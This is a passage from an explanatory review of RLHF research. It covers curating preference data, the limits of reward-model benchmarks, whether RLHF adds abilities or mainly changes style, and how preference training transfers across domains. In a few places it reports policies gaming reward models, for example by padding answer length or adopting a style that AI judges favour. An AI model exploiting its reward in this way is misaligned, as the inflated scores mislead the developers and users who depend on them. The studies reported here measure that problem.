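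Much of the gain may come from changing the KL penalty. In a separate test with a single run per method, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new penalty 67.5% and the full method 71.7%. The researchers also compressed the weights so much that a pair whose probability had fallen by a factor of e^100 would still count for about 90% as much as before. Weakening the original penalty did not achieve the same result, so moving the reference point seems to matter in itself.

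### Forty million pairs

Most public preference data now comes from language models, and much of it has never been checked by a person.

Developers can collect millions of such pairs at little cost, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that quantity does not make up for quality. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In an ablation on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on a reward model trained on a small starting set.

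They then built a process to sort good pairs from bad ones. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, labelled a "gold" set under a strict protocol. AI models labelled a larger "silver" set, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver set, tested it on the gold set, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong.

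The second stage used no human labour. The team checked tens of millions of remaining pairs against the best reward model so far and another trained only on human-verified labels. AI models relabelled pairs where the best reward model disagreed with the original label. The team kept 26 million pairs.

The average benchmark scores of the reward models after eight rounds of the first stage show how much the human part contributed:

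| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtering by AI and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

The last row suggests that many rejected pairs had the wrong label. When people checked a sample from the second stage, they agreed with 92% of the reversals.

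The annotators' instructions and tools made a large difference. In a one-round experiment, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4, which could be chance, since the batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points. When annotators had notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed, the score was 72.1. With the full protocol, which included search engines and advanced AI models, it was 74.2. The "human" contribution in the table above is therefore the work of people with good instructions and AI tools. The work was also slow. The team made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

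The better reward models also produced better policies. After supervised fine-tuning, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size lowered this to 31.6, while the new one raised it to 40.9. The new reward model had both far more training data and cleaner labels, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

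*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined five widely used public datasets for DPO. In four of them, an independent reward model agreed with the label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. The other 20 to 30% aren't necessarily mislabelled, because the reward model has its own biases and some pairs contain nearly identical responses.

The researchers used the reward model's scores, together with ratings of the prompts, to select a smaller mixture from all five datasets. Their first attempt kept only high-quality prompts and pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label. A Llama model trained on this mixture averaged 54.2 on 14 benchmarks, against 54.0 for the best existing dataset, but did worse on coding and explicit instructions. The filter had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code raised the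 average to 55.4. Adding another 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, from prompts of only average quality, raised it to 56.0. The final mixture was 30% smaller than the best existing dataset and gave better results on all eight models tested. Strict filtering can therefore do more harm by narrowing coverage than good by improving label quality.

### People, AI judges and people with AI tools

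Liu and colleagues also compared sources of labels directly, by having each label the gold set again:

| Source of the new labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The percentages show how often the new labels matched the team's original ones. Objective pairs have an uncontroversial answer, while people might reasonably differ on subjective pairs.

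The table doesn't measure accuracy. The original labellers had search engines and AI models, which puts people without such tools at a disadvantage. In the last row, the AI models saw examples labelled by the same team, so they could learn its standards as well as its knowledge. A team with different tastes might have produced a different ranking, at least for the subjective pairs.

People without tools did better than AI models alone by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones, where a tool has less to check. Liu and colleagues report that, in their experience, AI models are more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, because few annotators are experts in every branch of either.

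Each source makes mistakes that the policy is likely to make too, and those are the ones training can't correct:

- **Crowd workers and other non-experts** share common misconceptions with the text that language models learn from and, like the raters of the story questions, tend to accept a wrong answer that reads well.
- **Experts** catch more factual errors in their own field. On questions of judgement, their labels can depend on which expert a developer hires, as the psychiatrists' ratings did, and the policy then learns one school's approach as if it were the only correct one.
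- **AI judges** pass on their own blind spots and their taste in language, according to a survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, who argue the point without testing it. If the judge and the policy learned from similar data, the judge may well accept the policy's typical mistakes.
- **People with AI help** can check more, but they may adopt the assistant's errors. Liu and colleagues forbade their annotators to rely entirely on an AI model, and required a search engine for factual claims.

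Liu and colleagues combined the judgements of several AI models because this reduces errors that only one of the models makes. It does not reduce errors that all of them share.

AI critics point out flaws in a response before a person judges it. The Skywork protocol did something similar for objective pairs. An AI model first judged whether each response was correct, and an annotator then read the response and made the final decision. The researchers added this step to save time and did not measure its effect separately. They also did not compare crowd workers with experts, or train a policy on each kind of label and have people judge the results. Their experiments are good evidence for giving raters tools, but do not show how much expertise helps.

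Developers already replace old human labels with AI ones. For the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and ignored the human preferences that came with them. All the rewards came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with a length penalty.

### Why benchmark scores predict policies poorly

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first toolkit for this purpose. It measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

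Two reward models with similar benchmark scores can have very different effects on the policy they train. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that did about equally well on three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but in one the policy's average performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed.

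*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy on Arena-Hard. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. The policy mostly learned to write longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The larger reward model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics but made almost no difference to coding.

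The broadest test, in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), covered 17 reward models. Scores on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the quality of the resulting policies, while scores on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. The researchers designed their benchmark to test cultural awareness, so it may not predict other qualities as well.

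One reason for the poor predictions is that a benchmark's fixed responses differ from those the trained policy writes. This should matter less for best-of-N, which chooses among the starting model's own responses, and benchmarks do predict its results better. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher scores gave larger best-of-N gains in coding and mathematics. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also found a strong correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-N results. This benchmark is harder than the original *RewardBench*. The reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, mostly for prompts that had never been public, and leading models score about 20 points lower.

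For PPO, the benchmark was useful but not sufficient for choosing a reward model. A high-scoring reward model could produce a much worse policy if it came from a different family of models than the policy did. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using a reward model from the same family, but such a model is also more likely to share the policy's blind spots.

Another reason is that benchmarks count every ranking mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes hardly affect training and that others even help. In their simplest case, each update pushes a response up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a policy can give three answers:

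| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push with true rewards | Push if the decent answer gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.60 | 0 | −0.156 | −0.030 |
| Decent | 0.35 | 0.6 | +0.119 | −0.018 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 1 | +0.037 | +0.048 |

Suppose a policy can give a poor, decent or excellent answer. With perfectly correct rewards, training reinforces the decent answer about three times as strongly as the excellent one, because the policy gives it more often. The policy can then keep giving decent answers for a very long time before it improves. If the reward model wrongly scores the decent answer as low as the poor one, an error that would lower its benchmark score, the policy avoids this delay and the probability of the excellent answer rises faster from the start.

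Mistakes about very improbable responses matter little either, because the policy rarely produces them. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, but the researchers also tested the idea on real language models. They adjusted ranking accuracy to give more weight to harmful mistakes, and the adjusted scores usually predicted the results of RLHF better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. The same mistake can be harmful for one policy and harmless for another, so Shang and colleagues argue that rating a reward model properly requires considering the policy it will train.

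The surest way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) consider this too expensive for routine use. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, they ran the full test on a crowdsourcing platform, then looked for cheaper measurements that would have predicted the outcome.

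## Does RLHF add abilities or mainly change style?

Most of the evidence suggests that RLHF changes how a language model writes and makes its existing abilities easier to use, but seldom adds new ones. This evidence is weaker than it appears because several of the best-known studies tested supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, and some measured which answers people preferred, not which were correct.

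### What would count as a new ability?

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of mathematics problems before training and 50% afterwards. Training may have improved access to an ability the model already had, by getting it to work step by step instead of giving a number straight away. Or it may have added a new ability, so that the model now solves problems it could not have solved before under any prompt. If the score had stayed at 20% while people liked the answers more, only the style would have changed, meaning the wording, layout, length or tone.

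A comparison with the base model can separate these cases, provided that the base model gets a good prompt and many tries:

| What training changed | Correct answers on the first try | Base model with a good prompt and many tries |
|---|---|---|
| Style | No more than before | Solves what the trained model solves |
| Access | More than before | Solves what the trained model solves |
| New ability | More than before | Still fails on some of these problems |

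Suppose the base model solves a certain problem on 2% of its tries and the trained model on 60%. In 200 tries, the base model has a 98% chance of solving it at least once, so training has improved access to an ability the model already had. If the base model's chance were one in a billion per try, all 200 tries would almost certainly fail, and the ability would be new for practical purposes. The boundary between improved access and a new ability depends on how many tries one allows, because a language model assigns some probability, however small, to every possible text. This comparison also requires answers that are hard to guess, since random guessing on a question with four options gets at least one of ten tries right 94% of the time.

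### The case for style in 2023

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for the later training. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, mostly from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and had crowd workers compare its responses with those of other models on 300 prompts.

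The workers judged LIMA's response to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and judged that 44 met the request, including 25 that were excellent.

LIMA had no RLHF, so the study can't show what RLHF does. DaVinci003 started from a different base model and was trained on different data, and either difference could explain why it lost to LIMA. A proper test would have continued training LIMA with RLHF. The study also relied on people's preferences between responses to prompts that mostly asked for advice, explanations or creative writing.

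Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared chat models with their base models token by token. They took a chat model's responses to 1,000 prompts, gave the base model the same text up to each point, and recorded how highly it ranked the token that the chat model had chosen next. For a small Llama 2 chat model trained with RLHF, the two models' first choices matched at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while names and facts tended to match. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning showed similar results, so the pattern is not specific to RLHF.

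If so little changes, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. Strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on ratings of six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and depth. Those fine-tuned versions included the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which was trained with RLHF.

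The token counts show how often the two models differ, but not how much each difference changes the response. In a 200-token response, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may be the "cannot" that turns an answer into a refusal. The base model was also continuing the chat model's text throughout, so once a response begins "I'm sorry, but I", both models will probably go on to refuse, even if the base model would never have begun that way.

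### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

Scores on individual exams changed considerably in both directions. Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7% and chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. The fall amounts to four questions out of 30 and the rise to eight out of 60, so both changes could well be due to chance.

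The prompts included example questions with explained answers, which showed the base model what format to use. This removed much of the advantage that RLHF might have given by making existing abilities easier to draw out. The result is therefore good evidence that RLHF did not make GPT-4 better at exams once it had a suitable prompt, but it doesn't show how the two models compare without one. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because the RLHF model was better at following instructions, which would have made the comparison uneven.

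RLHF helped more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that come with tempting false answers. For example, a model asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks may choose the proverb over the fact. GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions, but it improved greatly after RLHF. The base model had presumably read that old dogs can learn, so RLHF seems to have helped it use knowledge it already had. OpenAI did not test that explanation or check whether the RLHF data contained any of the questions.

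The model's calibration got worse after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, so answers it gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. After post-training, its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. OpenAI does not explain why, but reweighting existing responses could be the cause. Suppose the base model gives one answer 70% and another 30%, and the first is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the first answer 2 points higher, the ideal policy at β = 1 gives it 95%. The policy's first choice is still right 70% of the time, so its exam score would not change, but the 95% probability is too high.

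### Right format, wrong answer

LIMA's results leave open whether a small number of examples is also enough for tasks with checkable answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, using supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores followed a power law in the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in data multiplied the score by roughly the same factor over the range tested, which ended at 15,000 examples or fewer, depending on the task.

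The researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes to see what was improving. After 100 examples, the models had largely learned the required format, and more data improved it little, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. Someone skimming the 100-example model's responses might therefore conclude that it had learned the task, when it had learned only the format of a solution.

They then trained the same Llama 3 model in two ways, once on LIMA's 1,000 examples and once on 1,000 examples of the task:

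| | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics: correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics: preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions: correct | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions: preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the AI judge nearly always preferred the model that was wrong far more often, but on the multi-step questions it favoured the more accurate one. Preferences can therefore agree with correctness, but the preferences alone don't show whether they do. Because the judge was an AI model using LIMA's judging prompt, the experiment doesn't show how often people would make the same mistake.

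A further experiment used 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. The researchers put the relevant event in the prompt and asked questions that needed one more step, such as who is the father of a year's most-streamed singer. The base model answered 34% correctly. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on LIMA's general examples and 71% after fine-tuning on older multi-step questions. Training that taught nothing specific about the task therefore produced more than a third of the larger improvement.

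Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that models do not learn all their abilities in pre-training, but their results don't quite establish this. The results show that a few examples are not enough to reach the highest scores. However, the researchers did not sample the base model many times to see whether it could already solve the same problems. They concede that training may have taught the models to apply their reasoning rather than to reason better, and they leave RLHF to future work.

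### Separating the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a chat model's improvement over its base model is superficial. A language model turns the text so far into an internal representation, which its final output layer converts into a score for every possible next token. The researchers trained only the base model's output layer to imitate the chat model and froze the rest. The resulting model can choose different words but still relies on the base model's representation of the text, so any improvement it fails to reproduce must come from changes deeper in the chat model.

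They used Llama 2 models, whose chat versions had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF:

| Version | School mathematics, 7B | School mathematics, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Full chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

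The new output layer recovered on average 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. It also recovered all of the reduction in toxic and unsafe responses. On these tests, refusing a dangerous request seems to depend largely on how the response begins.

In one of their examples, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it worked in steps and found the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The full chat model followed the same steps and got the right total, $694. Under Lin and colleagues' measure, the change from 8 to 6 is one shifted token among many, but it determines whether the answer is correct.

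This seems to conflict with the GPT-4 exams, where RLHF made no difference to accuracy. One reason may be that the prompts for GPT-4's base model included worked examples of exam questions, whereas URIAL's examples are about general chat. The Llama 2 chat models' improvement in mathematics may also have come from supervised fine-tuning, which they had as well as RLHF. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the two stages together, so their result shows that post-training changed more than style, but not whether RLHF alone did.

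### Style in human-vote rankings

Lambert argues in *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to the RLHF textbook, that changes in style matter, because people value the way a book retells familiar facts and a clear answer is more useful than a muddled one with the same content. Lambert compares explanations of RLHF from two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Tülu 3. The supervised fine-tuned version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The preference-tuned version gave similar information at greater length, with numbered points, bold headings and lists of applications and challenges.

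Whether that is an improvement depends on the reader, and Lambert acknowledges that developers have often pushed it too far. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that DPO raised human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. This trade-off is not inevitable, since preference tuning raised the smaller Olmo 3 Think model's scores in both chat and mathematics. Lambert is arguing about what makes an answer valuable, and human preferences are reasonable evidence of that, but they don't establish whether the model can do anything new.

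Style also affects how models rank. Chatbot Arena originally ranked models by its users' votes alone. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that ran it, published a second ranking that controls for the length of answers and the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. It did this by adding these features to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + effect of the differences in style

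Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Suppose also that A's answers are longer, and that a length difference of this size adds 0.30 to the log-odds, as estimated from all the votes. The remaining 0.11 is the difference in strength, so A should win about 53% of the votes when the answers are equally long.

After the correction, according to Arena, which now runs the site, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the best version of GPT-4o for first place. Later rankings control for more factors. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and how positive the answer sounds, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adds loading time.

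Even a controlled ranking is an imperfect measure of ability. Correcting for length removes some of the credit for answers that are longer because they are more complete, and no correction can remove the effect of features that nobody has thought to count. Developers can also tune their models to the votes in other ways. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines private testing and selective reporting of scores on the site, and argues that unequal access to the site's data allowed some developers to overfit to the leaderboard. A model that rises in such a ranking after RLHF may have better style, better access to its abilities or both.

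### Measuring superficiality in bits

Part of the dispute came from vague terms. If 1,000 examples bring a model to a decent score and 10,000 bring it to a better one, supporters of the hypothesis can point to the first fact and critics to the second. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a quantity:

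C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, if the program can use a model with weights θ at no cost

In terms of program length, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program if it is written from scratch, but only a short one if it can call a pre-trained model. For example, a program written from scratch to score 90% on school mathematics problems in ordinary English would have to handle language, planning and arithmetic, and would presumably be very long. With a pre-trained model, it may need only a few lines and a good prompt. The difference in length is the amount of information the model already contains about the task.

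No general method can compute the length of the shortest successful program, so the researchers wrote the shortest ones they could, which gives an upper limit on the true length. Some programs contained a compressed prompt. Others contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering. A third group contained the weights of an adapter, a small add-on to the model's network. The researchers did not count standard Python libraries towards the length.

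This puts three older arguments on one scale. Researchers had called fine-tuning superficial because it needed little data, because it changed few weights, or because a prompt could replace it. Each argument corresponds to a different part of the same curve, since prompts usually gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium ones, and adapters among the longest.

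The experiments tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and instructions that a program can verify, such as writing only in lower case. The base models alone solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In translation, 499 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The best scores for following instructions required slightly over a megabyte.

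These figures are compatible with both Zhou's and Raghavendra's findings. The first few hundred bytes bring most of the gain, and each further point takes far more bytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also use the framework to object to Chen and colleagues, who counted a change as superficial only if the output layer could express it. They see no reason why superficial changes should be confined to that layer. On mathematics, retraining it gave programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives.

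They then compared models before and after post-training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the base model needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on instructions. After post-training, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, so the required length fell by a factor of 500 for mathematics and 2,500 for instructions. The fall was far greater for SmolLM3, because the base model's score in mathematics levelled off only at 6.2 gigabytes. Post-training thus provides in advance most of what a user would otherwise have to add with examples or adapters.

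The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following instructions, and no program the researchers tried brought the base model that far. The gains might reflect new ability, or the researchers might have missed a better program. Post-training data for both models included training material for these two benchmarks, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect. The comparison also seems to start from the end of the first training stage, in which case it includes a middle stage that, for SmolLM3, covered another 3.2 trillion tokens.

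All three tasks have answers that can be scored automatically, which makes this stronger evidence about ability than LIMA's votes. But it doesn't test RLHF, because the paper describes Olmo 3's post-training as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A short program also doesn't mean that the change was easy to find. The researchers counted only the finished program, so an adapter counts as small even if they needed hundreds of thousands of examples to train it.

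The same calculation shows how little information raters can contribute. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and a ranking of nine responses at most 18.5. InstructGPT's raters ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, so their rankings carry at most about 76 kilobytes in total. That is far too little to teach a model chemistry or French, but plenty for selecting among things the model can already do, as the results for short programs show. The prompts and written demonstrations added more information, but the ranked responses came from the models.

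### When reinforcement learning could go further

A model may gain a new ability without receiving much new information. A chess program, for example, can improve by playing against itself, even though the rules of chess contain little information. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that training creates a capability if it extends the range of behaviour a model can reach in practice, with a limited number of samples and a limited amount of search. Making behaviour already within that range more likely counts as eliciting a capability. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiments.

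Reinforcement learning that keeps a model near a reference model can produce large gains just by eliciting abilities the reference model already has. Suppose a base model writes a correct solution once in 1,000 tries, and correct solutions earn a reward of 1 while others earn 0. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes the correct solution 96% of the time. Anyone who had sampled the base model a few thousand times would have found the solution, even though the gain would look like a new ability on a benchmark. Li and Liu therefore want researchers to sample the base model this way before claiming that training created an ability.

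Some behaviour is out of reach because it requires a long series of unlikely steps. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, a complete proof takes ten billion attempts on average, so a reward for finished proofs will almost never have anything to reinforce. If a checker can confirm each step, the model can retry a step until it succeeds, which takes about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Training on proofs found this way could give the model an ability that ordinary sampling would not have revealed. Search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools and interaction with an environment can all help in this way, according to Li and Liu, and supervised fine-tuning can pass on the results as well as reinforcement learning can. If the model lacks a necessary fact altogether, it has to get it from new data or a tool.

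RLHF for chat usually has few of these aids. Raters compare complete responses, and the KL penalty discourages large departures from the original model. RLHF is then more likely to elicit existing abilities than to add new ones, which fits the GPT-4 exam scores. But this is due to the usual set-up rather than to human feedback itself. The simulated robot that learned to do backflips in 2017 began with no such skill. Because people compared clips of its early attempts, the reward model could favour movements that were closer to a backflip. Raters could guide a language model in the same way by judging its intermediate steps, if they could tell which steps were progress.

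## Does training on some tasks improve behaviour on others?

Preference training on one kind of task usually improves behaviour on closely related tasks too. Results are inconsistent on tasks less like the training data, and in one deliberately artificial experiment, training on one set of prompts ruined behaviour on another.

A developer might have human comparisons of Reddit summaries but want a model that also summarises news. If the developer trains the policy on news articles without collecting new labels, success depends mainly on whether the reward model can score news summaries accurately after learning only from comparisons of Reddit summaries. If the developer trains the policy only on Reddit posts, the reward model never scores a news summary during training, and success depends on whether what the policy learned from Reddit posts also helps it summarise news.

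To test the reward model, the developer can have people compare pairs of news summaries and count how often the reward model agrees with their rankings. The developer needs to compare this rate with how often two people agree on such pairs. To test the policy, people or an AI judge can compare its news summaries with a fixed reference and with summaries the model wrote before preference training. Best-of-N sampling also tests the reward model, because it uses the reward model to choose among summaries without changing the policy. If choosing the best of 16 summaries helps about as much with news as with Reddit posts, the reward model generalises to news.

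### From Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They used SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 to make 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were out-of-distribution (different in kind from the training data).

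The reward model did well, matching the human choice on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. People also agreed with each other less often about news (roughly 66%, compared with 70% for Reddit).

GPT-4 judged the policies by comparing each summary with a human-written one. Best-of-16 did best in both domains, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF was no more robust to the change of domain than SFT. Best-of-16's similar drop suggests that the SFT model generated worse summaries to choose from, not that the reward model chose badly among them.

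The RLHF model's lead on news may partly reflect GPT-4's preferences. To check, Kirk and colleagues had people judge outputs for 25 inputs per test set. On news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. People preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but it doesn't confirm the lead.

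RLHF did better on general instructions, where Kirk and colleagues tested existing models from the AlpacaFarm project on three sets of prompts: new ones generated in the same way as the training prompts, a mixed collection called AlpacaEval, and requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. RLHF performed best on all three. Compared with the first set, its performance fell about as much as SFT's on AlpacaEval but much less on the multi-step requests. The researchers suggest that RLHF may help most when prompts are furthest from the training data, but they found this on one dataset and describe their results on generalisation as mixed.

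It is hard to judge by eye how much new inputs differ from the training data. In an experiment with another family of models, SFT models trained only on posts from a relationships forum summarised posts from other forums almost as well. Performance dropped more when models trained on short posts had to summarise long ones.

### Five ways of learning from preferences

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) again used Reddit and news text, with newer models and five training methods: DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. ORPO combines imitation with a preference term and needs no reference model. GRPO, much like RLOO, scores each response against the average for its prompt.

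The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained only on Reddit data. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to the human-written one.

| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 |
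| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

The gap between Reddit and news is 32 points for DPO and 4 points for GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods trained on a fixed set of pairs specialise too much in the source domain, because every update reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred responses in that set. PPO and GRPO instead train on responses that the policy generates during training, which change as it learns.

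But the gap between Reddit and news scores is a poor measure of transfer. GRPO's gap is small mainly because it gained so little on Reddit. PPO got worse on Reddit, which the researchers attribute partly to forgetting and unstable training. Compared with SFT, DPO added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so nearly three quarters of its improvement carried over. DPO, PPO and GRPO scored within two points of each other on news, so a developer who cares about both kinds of summary would choose DPO from this table because of its larger gain on Reddit. ORPO is the only one of the five methods that did not improve on SFT for news.

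Ordinary examples from the new domain helped about as much as the preferences did. Mixing human-written news summaries into the SFT data, without any preference tuning, gave a score of 57.3 on news.

The second shift was smaller, from questions on Reddit's AskEngineers forum to questions on AskCulinary. The models trained on engineering questions tended to answer cooking questions in an engineering style. Asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour the bird, one explained that they stop it sticking and soak up fat that could otherwise smoke or catch fire. The ordinary AI judge rated such answers as helpful, so at first there seemed to be hardly any loss. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, the engineering-trained DPO model's score on cooking fell from 61.5 to 57.6.

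They take this as evidence of a hidden mismatch, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model fine-tuned on cooking answers also lost 3.5 points under the stricter judge, and training on engineering can't have caused that drop.

In a third test, on safety, models learned from preferences about cybercrime prompts and then responded to prompts about violence. After KTO training, 74.5% of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's responses to cybercrime prompts and 76.5% of its responses to violence prompts passed an automatic safety check, up from 35.9% and 48.2% for the base model. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to violence. Llama trained by GRPO reached only 43.9% and 39.5%. This result is little evidence about transfer, because the training had barely worked on cybercrime.

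### What labels from a stronger model recover

A developer with no human preference data for news summaries can use a model to generate some. For each news article, Karouzos and colleagues had a larger "teacher" model write a summary, and labelled it as better than the human-written one without anyone comparing the two. Training on these pseudo-labels raised the DPO model's score on news from 58.1 to 78.5. Using SFT to imitate the teacher's summaries worked better, scoring 83.4.

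The subject matter of the labels was important, but their number made little difference. When the teacher summarised Reddit posts instead of news, DPO reached only 62.9 on news. With a tenth of the news labels, it still reached 77.1.

These scores are partly circular. The training labels always rank the teacher's summary above the human one, and the test measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's summary to the human one. A model that had only learned a style AI judges like would score well. The researchers compared their judge's preferences with people's only on the engineering and cooking questions.

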